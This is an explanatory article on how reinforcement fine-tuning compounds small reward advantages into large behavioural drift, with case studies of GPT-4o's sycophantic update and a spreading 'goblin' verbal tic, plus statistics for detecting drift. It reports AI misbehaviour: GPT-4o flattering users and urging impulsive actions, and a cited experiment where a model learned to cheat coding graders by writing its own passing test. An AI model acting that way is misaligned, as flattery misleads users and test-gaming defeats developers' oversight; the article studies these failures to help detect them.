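# Detecting cumulative behavioural drift across reinforcement fine-tuning checkpoints

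## How reinforcement fine-tuning makes a rewarded habit grow

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. By then the model has learned to continue text by training on a huge body of writing (pretraining), and it can usually follow instructions after training on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). Developers then score answers the model generates and adjust it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Chat assistants get much of their manner from this stage, and reasoning models get much of their skill at mathematics and code from it.

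The same procedure can strengthen habits nobody asked for. If answers containing a certain phrase score slightly better, each adjustment makes the phrase slightly more common. After enough adjustments it may turn up everywhere, even though no two consecutive versions of the model differ much.

### The training loop

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The same prompt can therefore yield many different responses, each with some probability, however small.

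*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement fine-tuning as a loop. The training program picks prompts from a collection and samples responses from the model. A reward function scores each response. An optimisation algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that responses with higher reward become more probable. The changed model produces the next batch of responses. The model therefore trains on its own output, and whatever one update makes more common will also be more common in the training data for the next.

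The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Many updates may happen between checkpoints. The starting model is the model before the first update of the run.

### Proxy reward and gold-standard reward

The reward usually comes from a learned model or a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of the two a person would prefer. That prediction is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks, for example, whether the final answer to a sum is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. The mathematics below applies to both because the standard objective differs only in the source of the reward (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

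Either way, the score only approximates what developers want. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call a reward model "always a proxy for the underlying task preferences", and add that models trained against one can exploit its errors. A program that checks sums is a closer proxy, but it can confirm the answer without assessing how the response reads. The score that training maximises is called the proxy reward. A gold-standard reward, or gold reward, is a more trusted score that developers keep out of training and use only to check the proxy. It might come from careful human raters or a larger reward model, and it can still be wrong.

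### KL divergence

Most training recipes also limit how far the model may move, and for that they need a measure of distance. The usual one is KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). If p(y) is the probability that the old model gives to response y, and q(y) the probability under the new one, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) ),

with the sum running over all possible responses. It is the average, over responses sampled from the new model, of the log of how much more probable the new model makes them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical models score zero.

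Suppose a behaviour appears in 10% of the old model's responses and 20% of the new model's, and nothing else has changed. The sum then has only two terms: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or 0.139 − 0.094, which is about 0.044 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.037, so KL divergence depends on which model comes first, unlike an ordinary distance.

The two-term shortcut works because the responses within each group kept their relative probabilities. More generally, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that, for two behaviours with no responses in common, the divergence splits into a part for changes in each behaviour's share of responses and a part for changes within each behaviour. The Responses within a behaviour can change even when its share stays the same.

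### How the odds multiply

In an idealised version of fine-tuning, each round replaces the model's current distribution p with the distribution q that maximises average reward minus τ times KL(q‖p). The temperature τ, a positive number, controls how strongly the KL term penalises moving away from p. Without that term, the best solution would put all its probability on the top-scoring responses. Korbak and his co-authors treat preventing this collapse as the reason for having the penalty.

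The solution takes a few lines of calculus, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Differentiate with respect to each q(y), subject to the probabilities summing to one, and the result is ln q(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/τ + a constant. Taking exponentials gives

q(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y)/τ ) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The new model is the old one, reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

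Suppose, next, that every response showing some behaviour earns Δ more reward than every response without it, and that rewards are otherwise equal. The odds of the behaviour are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. In that ratio Z cancels, and so does the reward that both groups share. What remains is

new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/τ).

The factor does not depend on how common the behaviour already is. Each further round, starting from the updated model, multiplies the odds by the same factor, so after K rounds they have grown by a factor of exp(KΔ/τ). *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version, in which K rounds are equivalent to a single update from the starting model at temperature τ/K. Forty small updates at temperature τ therefore produce the same model as one large update at τ/40. The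 paper also shows that average reward never falls along this path, so the drift would look like improvement on a chart of the proxy reward.

Korbak and his co-authors read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On that reading, repeated rounds count the same evidence again, so the belief grows stronger without any new information.

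The running example is a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of the starting model's responses. It could be a stock metaphor or mentions of goblins, a habit that one deployed model did pick up. Its odds rise by a factor of 1.2 per checkpoint, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.18τ if each checkpoint is one round, or a much smaller advantage if each checkpoint covers many rounds.

| Checkpoint | Odds relative to the start | Behaviour rate | Change since the previous checkpoint |
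|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | none |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.6% | 0.1 points |
| 20 | 38 | 3.7% | 0.6 points |
| 30 | 237 | 19% | 2.7 points |
| 40 | 1,470 | 60% | 4.5 points |

The behaviour rate is the share of sampled responses, on a fixed set of prompts, that show the behaviour. It follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. In this run, the rate stays below 4% for the first half and then rises until most responses show the behaviour, even though the training stays the same throughout, with a constant multiplier of 1.2.

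### Where the idealised model departs from real training

These figures are arithmetic on an idealised model. Nobody measured them in a training run, and the assumptions behind them deserve a closer look.

This model assumes that the habit's advantage is constant. Real rewards vary for many reasons besides the habit, so the multiplier is the average of exp(r/τ) among responses with the habit divided by the same average among responses without it, and that ratio shifts as training changes both groups. A habit may also raise the reward on some prompts and not on others. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned two styles of reasoning were trained on mixtures in which problems suited to the "forward" style made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the total. The share of forward-style responses rose or settled to match the share of those problems and stayed there, so this kind of growth can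 stop well short of 100%. The algorithm can change the advantage too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO, a widely used method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, and derives a different recursion for the success rate, which can have several values at which the rate stops changing.

The table also assumes that each update follows the formula exactly, whereas practical algorithms approximate it from a finite batch of samples. A habit that doesn't appear in a batch receives no reward there, whatever its advantage would have been, so the early growth of a rare habit will be less steady than the table suggests, and may never start.

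The derivation's most important assumption is probably that KL divergence is measured from the model just before each round. Many recipes instead measure it from the starting model throughout. The formula then allows only one reweighting in total, so the odds can rise by a factor of exp(Δ/τ) over the whole run before growth stops. How much this limits the habit depends on τ. Growing from 0.1% to 60% takes a total factor of 1,470, which requires an advantage of about 7.3τ. If τ is 0.001 and a correct answer scores 1 point, an advantage of less than 0.01 points is enough. Developers can also replace the reference with a recent checkpoint during the run (a reference reset), which lets the compounding resume. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which covers generators of the kind used for images rather than language models, calls the result "accumulated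 tilting" and links it to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designers did not want.

### Why a rare habit can be the seed

Because the formula multiplies existing probabilities, it cannot raise a probability of zero. The habits most likely to grow are therefore ones the starting model already has, perhaps at a rate too low for anyone to have noticed.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own small models, of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. Most studies start with a model whose pretraining data is secret, which makes it hard to tell where a habit came from. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. Two had solutions written as code, in different styles, and one had solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then ran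 reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of format, and counted how often the models used each format as training went on.

The format still changed quickly. One 150-million-parameter model began with 28% of its responses in the style of a code dataset called TinyGSM and 62% in the style of another, OpenMathInstruct1. Within one pass over the training problems, nearly all its responses were in the TinyGSM style. As in the derivation, the likely reason is that TinyGSM-style answers were right more often, so they received higher reward on average even though the reward did not target format. In a model pretrained only on TinyGSM, even the quotation marks around code comments went from mixed use to a single convention.

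The study suggests that the winning format cannot be predicted from the starting model. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting mix of formats hardly changed and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, yet the run converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with worse accuracy. The 1-billion-parameter model, trained on all three sets, amplified ordinary-language solutions, which had been its rarest format and not its most accurate one. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some of the losing formats but did not reverse the preference. Expert iteration, which restarts from the original model for each round of fine-tuning, produced only a mild shift. Zhao and colleagues suspect that restarting is the reason, which fits the argument about moving references, although they did not isolate its effect.

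These were small models doing mathematics, and a format at 28% is not rare. Clay and colleagues tested a case closer to the running example. They rewarded several models for producing one exact film quotation and estimated its frequency from 10,000 samples before and after training. A model that began at 3.52% finished at 99.9%. One that began at 0.48% reached 10%, and one that began at 0.31% reached only 0.71%. Models that began at zero stayed there. A habit that began at 0.1% might well have failed to grow in that experiment.

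That result depends on an all-or-nothing reward, though. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, the model that began at about 0.5% reached nearly 50%. Partial credit also took another model from 3.92% to 92.2% on a competition mathematics problem, partly through solutions that differed from the reference solution. This bears on an unresolved dispute over whether reinforcement learning only amplifies old behaviour or can also build new behaviour. Reward models give graded scores, so a habit with weaker and stronger forms could plausibly grow from a lower starting rate than the film quotation could. Checking the starting model for suspicious habits is therefore worthwhile, but it will miss some of the habits that could grow.

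### Cumulative drift

Cumulative drift is the total change in behaviour since the starting model, however small each step was. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) bounds how far one exponential update can move a model. In the running example, this bound implies that each checkpoint lies at most about 0.004 nats from the one before, yet checkpoint 40 lies about 3.4 nats from the starting model. Since K rounds equal one update with K times the exponent, the bound on total drift grows with the square of K.

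Developers want much of this change. A model that solves more problems after training has drifted as intended. Drift is unintended when the designers did not want it or would not have approved it had they seen it, and neither the update formula nor the KL divergence distinguishes the two kinds. In the first of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the switch to TinyGSM style came with the largest gain in accuracy, but in the run with more OpenMathInstruct1, an equally complete switch came with a loss of accuracy. To tell such cases apart, someone has to examine particular behaviours or use a score more trustworthy than the proxy.

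Unintended drift can occur even when no habit has a reward advantage. Clay and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3, an open model, on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards. By step 400, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics had fallen from 86% to about 32%. Its scores on general knowledge and following instructions had dropped by only two or three points, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have seen little wrong.

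## Two cases from deployed models, GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins

OpenAI has published accounts of two habits that training strengthened in models it released to the public. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and from November 2025 a series of models mentioned goblins more and more often. Nobody outside the company can rerun the training, so OpenAI's explanations of why the habits arose remain untested.

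### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

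OpenAI had reviewed the update in several stages. Staff ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Internal experts talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI used tests for faults such as deception more to track progress than to block launches. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and measuring their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the product.

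The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about a change in tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the evaluations used in the launch decision measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the deployment process. The company launched the model despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call".

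Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, thought the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That seems right in hindsight, but the testers' description of the model as "slightly off" was weak grounds for delaying a launch. Counting how often the model agreed with users who were wrong would have given the testers numbers to support their concern.

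The A/B test could not supply those numbers. It also counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added as a reward signal. OpenAI thinks that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. If so, training on the ratings makes a model more agreeable, and testing on them makes the more agreeable model look better. A gold reward is useful only if it doesn't share the proxy's faults, and the A/B test probably shared them.

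It is hard to tell how new the thumbs signal was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, describes such ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, and attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

In its longer account, OpenAI says it usually tests many small adjustments to training separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates the result. This update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to the use of feedback, to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and to the freshness of the data. The company's "early assessment" was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory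 worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that the original mix of rewards scores a flattering answer 0.10 points below a plain one, and that two proposed changes each raise the flattering answer's relative score by 0.06 points. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.04 points lower, so its odds shrink at every round under the idealised update rule. With both changes, it scores 0.02 points higher and its odds grow. Testing each change separately would show flattery declining, even with an evaluation designed to detect it. Only a test of the combined model could reveal the problem. OpenAI did test the combined model, but without a measure of sycophancy.

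OpenAI published no reward figures and no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we don't know whether the real rewards behaved like this. It also gave no sycophancy rates for earlier versions of GPT-4o or for checkpoints within the run. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it may have been building up over earlier updates, but there is no published evidence that it was. Users noticed the flattery in this version within days of a single release. The incident is good evidence that changes can look harmless individually but do damage together, and that reviewers can miss a large change if they don't measure it. It is much weaker evidence that behaviour escalates gradually over a run.

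OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment review and give spot checks more weight. It would let behavioural problems, including problems of personality, block a launch even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It would offer some updates to volunteers first, in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It also conceded that its evaluations would not catch everything. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), published in January on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a way to look for faults that nobody had anticipated, by having reasoning models study how users respond.

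In its first account, OpenAI had also promised that users would be able to choose between several default personalities, and training for a feature of this kind produced the goblins.

### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), staff then began looking into the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

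A habit can be rare enough to look harmless even when it is growing at a worrying rate. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but if one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before, fewer than three in 10,000 would do so afterwards. In the running example, the rate grows by about this much between checkpoints 5 and 6 and is still below 0.3%.

A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, which both users and staff noticed. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 for each ChatGPT personality. Under the Nerdy personality, goblin mentions rose by 3,881%, to about 40 times their earlier frequency. They rose by 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional.

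The Nerdy personality came from a system prompt that told the model to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as in all other responses. An average over all of ChatGPT's traffic would have hidden most of this difference, because 97.5% of responses did not use the Nerdy personality.

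Reading single answers would not have helped much either. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reprinted one example that users had passed around, a remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins", which is fine as a joke. OpenAI also says that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. It contrasts the habit with the usual fault, where an evaluation score collapses or a training metric spikes and the problem can be traced to a particular change. The goblin habit became hard to miss only across several generations of models.

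The goblins are therefore the better of the two cases for studying cumulative drift, but most of the published figures compare releases rather than checkpoints from a single run, and releases can differ for many reasons. The percentages also have different baselines. The November figures measure the change after GPT-5.1 launched, while the later ones start from GPT-5.2, so multiplying them would not give the total growth since before the habit began. OpenAI suspects the habit began before GPT-5.1.

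The increase in the word "goblin" was easy to find once someone thought to count it. The idea came up because one researcher had happened to notice the word a few times and mentioned it while colleagues were already looking into tics. The sycophancy evaluations that OpenAI had promised in May would not have detected the increase.

### How OpenAI traced the cause

Mentions of goblins were concentrated in ChatGPT responses generated under a prompt that asked for playfulness. OpenAI reasoned that they would have been spread more evenly if the models had simply picked up an internet trend. The prompt could explain some of the mentions, but they seemed to increase from one release to the next, so the researchers suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

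The researchers first used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare how the training reward signals scored responses with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", sampled for the same task during training. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which outputs with creatures scored higher, not how much higher they scored. OpenAI does not give the size of the advantage. A small advantage could be enough to make the habit grow, since the odds compound, but without the size nobody can calculate how fast it should have grown.

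Comparing answers to the same task was a sensible precaution. A request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins than a question about tax, and the answers may also score higher for playfulness, so a comparison across tasks could have found a link even if the word itself had no effect. But even within the same task, answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. Replacing the goblin with a duller noun and scoring the answer again would help show whether the word itself or the other playfulness raised the score. OpenAI describes no such test. The difference may hardly matter for how the habit spread, because training makes the whole answer more likely, including the goblin, whichever part raised the score. It does matter for the remedy, because a reward that favours playful answers in general could encourage another verbal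 habit.

Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI refers only to a reward signal and does not say whether the scores came from people or a model.

The reward explained why mentions of goblins increased under the Nerdy prompt, but it applied only with that prompt, and mentions had increased elsewhere too. The researchers therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. These rates are the closest the investigation comes to a record of drift within a run. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The company concluded that the wider habit had probably come from the Nerdy training.

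The same proportional rise can look very different under two prompts. If goblins appeared in 2% of Nerdy answers and 0.02% of the others, a tenfold rise would take them to 20%, which is a nuisance, and 0.2%, which most readers would still miss. Equal proportional rises are hard to reconcile with the figures for released models, however. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose about fortyfold under Nerdy but less than doubled under the default personality. Perhaps the training samples came from a different period or mix of tasks, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

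Outside researchers have since tested whether a habit learned under one system prompt can spread to others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Echo Chamber*, cites the goblins as a motivation. The researchers took two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each for every combination of four habits and 15 system prompts, making 120 trained models. One habit was mentioning goblins. The training was supervised and used no reward. The researchers then measured each habit under the prompt used in training and under the others.

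How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under it and in 39% under other prompts. When it was a persona called Playful Mentor, which sounds like OpenAI's Nerdy, the habit stayed mostly under that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under the others. In general, the further a prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state, the less the habit spread. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

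The Playful Mentor result seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, but a further experiment makes that explanation more plausible again. Some models were trained first with no system prompt and then under a persona, and the habit taught in the second stage spread more widely than it did without the first. When both stages taught goblins, the gap between the training prompt and the other prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since the first stage had already taught the word under the default prompt. The sycophancy result is stronger evidence, because the gap also fell, from 20.7 points to 7.4, when the first stage had taught goblins instead. A commercial model goes through many rounds of training before and after it acquires a persona, so a habit may spread beyond that persona more easily than it would in a fresh model.

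The same paper includes one reinforcement learning experiment, where the habit was cheating on coding problems. The grader accepted any answer that defined its own test and passed it. Qwen did not cheat at first. After training under a prompt for programmers, it cheated in about 50% of its answers under that prompt and 54% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. A habit rewarded under one prompt had spread beyond it, as OpenAI says the goblins did. Neither experiment tests OpenAI's run, which involved far more training and a subtler habit, but together they make such spreading look quite possible, though not inevitable.

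Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread to other prompts by adding a KL penalty, applied only under the default prompt, that kept answers close to the starting model's. In Qwen, this cut goblin mentions under the other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed at about 60%. In principle, a developer could use this penalty to keep a playful persona without making every other persona playful too.

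### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and goblin mentions in that model's traffic dropped. But GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the personality was not the whole problem.

According to the company, the habit also entered the models through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's own outputs as training examples for this stage. If a reward has made a tic more common in those outputs, some of the examples will contain it, and training on them makes the model produce it more often, including in the next batch of outputs. The tic can then keep spreading without being rewarded. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised training data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found other creatures used as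 tic words, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This loop could explain how a habit passes from one release to the next, which reinforcement learning within a single run does not explain. Finding the words in the data shows that the route existed, but measuring how much of GPT-5.5's habit came through it would require training the model again without those examples.

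For later models, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. The habit had got into its training during the roughly four months between the first count in November and the retirement of the Nerdy personality in March. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request.

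The instruction also brought the problem to public attention. Mother Jones credits Wired with reporting it first, the day before OpenAI published its account. PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid", which is fair for GPT-5.5, since an instruction does not change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction and allow the goblin references again. The company said the investigation had produced new tools for auditing its models. It does not appear to have published a further account of the goblins since, so there is no public record of whether the filtering worked in later models.

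Some evidence from outside OpenAI supports the rise in creature words, though not the explanation for it. LM Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different chatbots, plotted creature words in the answers of successive GPT models on its own service, where the models had no instruction to avoid goblins, and said that the plot confirmed the rise. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an informal post written shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, reproduces Arena's statement and reports an attempt to find the goblins by hand.

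The attempt failed. The author spent about an hour asking five GPT models short questions, ten times each. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked for a favourite word beginning with G and ending in N, it answered "garden" nine times out of ten, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times out of ten to the first question and eight times out of ten to the second, so the habit seemed to have faded on these tests. The author took the results as evidence against the idea that training on feedback had caused the habit, but OpenAI soon reported that it had started with a reward signal. The habit consisted of metaphors in answers about other subjects, which these questions didn't test, and ten answers per question would probably have missed a rare metaphor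 anyway.

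## Why single samples and comparisons with the previous checkpoint miss slow change

Ten answers to each question were too few to find the goblins by hand. How many would have been enough depends on how common the habit was and which other model is used for comparison. Both effects are easy to calculate in the running example, where a habit grows from 0.1% of responses to 3.7% by checkpoint 20.

### Reading a handful of responses

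If a behaviour appears in a share p of responses, the probability that n independent responses all lack it is (1 − p)^n. At checkpoint 20, the habit is 37 times as common as it was at the start, but a reviewer who reads 20 responses still has a 47% chance of seeing no cases. The chance of seeing two or more is 17%, so a reviewer who sees any will usually see only one, and a single goblin looks like a joke. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the reviewer would have to read 80 responses at checkpoint 20, or 485 at checkpoint 10, when the rate is 0.6%.

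The same formula shows which rates a clean sample can rule out. If n responses contain no case, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the solution as p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is more than about 30, this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Twenty clean responses rule out only rates above 14%. Five hundred rule out rates above 0.6%, and about 3,000 are needed to rule out rates above 0.1%.

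The rule also assumes that the reader would recognise a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug trials, warns that finding zero events doesn't show that a drug is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked as well as how many patients they studied. OpenAI's testers read many of GPT-4o's answers, but no tester reported sycophancy.

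### Comparing neighbouring checkpoints

Instead of reading responses for anything odd, a developer can count a defined behaviour in samples from two models and test whether the rates differ. Two choices determine how large the samples must be. One is how often the test may report a difference when there is none, conventionally 5%. The other is the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, conventionally 80%. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number of samples needed from each model is approximately

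n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% (split between rises and falls) and 0.84 from the 80%.

Before rounding, the rates for checkpoints 19 and 20 are 3.099% and 3.696%. The numerator of the sample-size formula is then 7.84 × 0.0656, or 0.514, and the denominator is 0.0000356, so the test needs about 14,400 samples from each model. If checkpoint 20 is compared with the starting model instead, the numerator falls to 0.287 and the denominator rises to 0.00129, so about 220 samples from each are enough.

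| Model compared with checkpoint 20 | Its behaviour rate | Samples needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 19 | 3.1% | 14,400 |
| Checkpoint 15 | 1.5% | 840 |
| Checkpoint 10 | 0.6% | 340 |
| Starting model | 0.1% | 220 |

Most of the reduction in sample size comes from squaring the difference in rates. Checkpoint 20's rate is six times as far from the starting model's as from checkpoint 19's, which alone cuts the required sample by a factor of 36. The rest comes from the starting model's low rate, which makes its count less variable. The formula is rough when one model produces almost no cases, and an exact test would need a sample slightly larger than 220, but this barely changes the 65-fold reduction.

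Suppose the developer samples 500 responses per checkpoint. The habit will then appear in about 15 responses from checkpoint 19 and about 18 from checkpoint 20. The test has an 8% chance of finding a significant difference between them, barely above the 5% chance it would have if nothing had changed. Its power peaks at only 30%, when the habit appears in about half of responses. Some pair of adjacent checkpoints will probably give a significant result in the last ten steps of the run, but by then the habit is in a fifth or more of all responses, and most of the comparisons before and after that pair will show no significant difference.

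In addition to sampling noise, models give different answers when someone repeats a question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

Samples from successive checkpoints still contain evidence of drift. If the developer adds up the differences between successive checkpoints, the intermediate checkpoints cancel, leaving the difference between the last checkpoint and the first. The developer misses the drift only by judging each difference separately, finding nothing, and making the new checkpoint the next baseline.

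### When a chain of wins can end in a loss

Developers often rely on preferences instead of counts. In a head-to-head comparison, people or a judge model choose between two models' answers to the same prompt, and a new version passes if it beats the old one.

Suppose raters assign every answer a utility, a number measuring how good it is, and use the same scale in every comparison. Suppose also that the scale covers everything that matters. Let U(M) be the average utility of model M's answers. If each version is truly better than the last, then U(M₁) > U(M₀), U(M₂) > U(M₁), and so on up to M₄₀, so U(M₄₀) > U(M₀). If the final model is worse than the starting model, at least one of these assumptions must be false.

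This argument assumes that a win means a higher average utility, but a head-to-head comparison usually reports a win rate, which ignores the size of each win. A version that is slightly better on 60% of prompts and much worse on the other 40% wins 60% of the time while its average utility falls. Win rates can even form a cycle when every individual choice is consistent. Suppose model A's answers score 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability, model B's 1, 6 or 8, and model C's 2, 4 or 9. All three average 5, yet B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each in five of the nine possible pairings.

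Even when utility is fixed and complete, the losses at each step may be too small to notice. Suppose that raters in the running example always reject an answer with the habit if the other answer lacks it, and otherwise choose at random. Checkpoint 20 then wins 49.7% of its comparisons with checkpoint 19. No checkpoint in the run wins less than 47.7% against its predecessor, yet checkpoint 40 wins only 20% against the starting model. A test with 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so most of the losses between consecutive checkpoints would look like ties.

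A developer may also choose to accept small losses. Safety fixes or lower running costs can justify releasing a version that is slightly worse than the last, but a rule that allows a two-point loss each time doesn't limit the total loss. Medical statisticians call the same kind of decline across successive drugs bio-creep, and they study it by simulating approval rules.

Sometimes the criterion leaves out the behaviour, as OpenAI's A/B test left out sycophancy. Comparing with the starting model doesn't help in that case, because the same raters would leave it out again. The comparison can also miss a habit that raters do notice, if other improvements outweigh it. The final model is then better overall by the raters' own standard, and the transitivity argument holds, but the habit has still grown.

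Preferences may also be intransitive, meaning that a rater prefers B to A and C to B, yet A to C. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single scale of utility can represent such preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo for these cycles by taking three models at a time and showing it every pair of their answers in both orders. Its choices were inconsistent on 3.98% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.45% when all three were close. Neighbouring checkpoints are about as close as two models can be, so the rate for them is probably near the higher figure.

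But the circles mostly disappeared in the averages. Across 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no case where A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A, as long as the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. The remaining inconsistencies were mild. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was inconsistent on more than 20% of instructions however far apart the models were, largely because it favoured answers based on their position. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found less intransitivity in a stronger judge, and cites evidence that human preferences can be intransitive. With a capable judge that sees both orders, intransitivity alone looks too weak to move a model far from its starting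 point.

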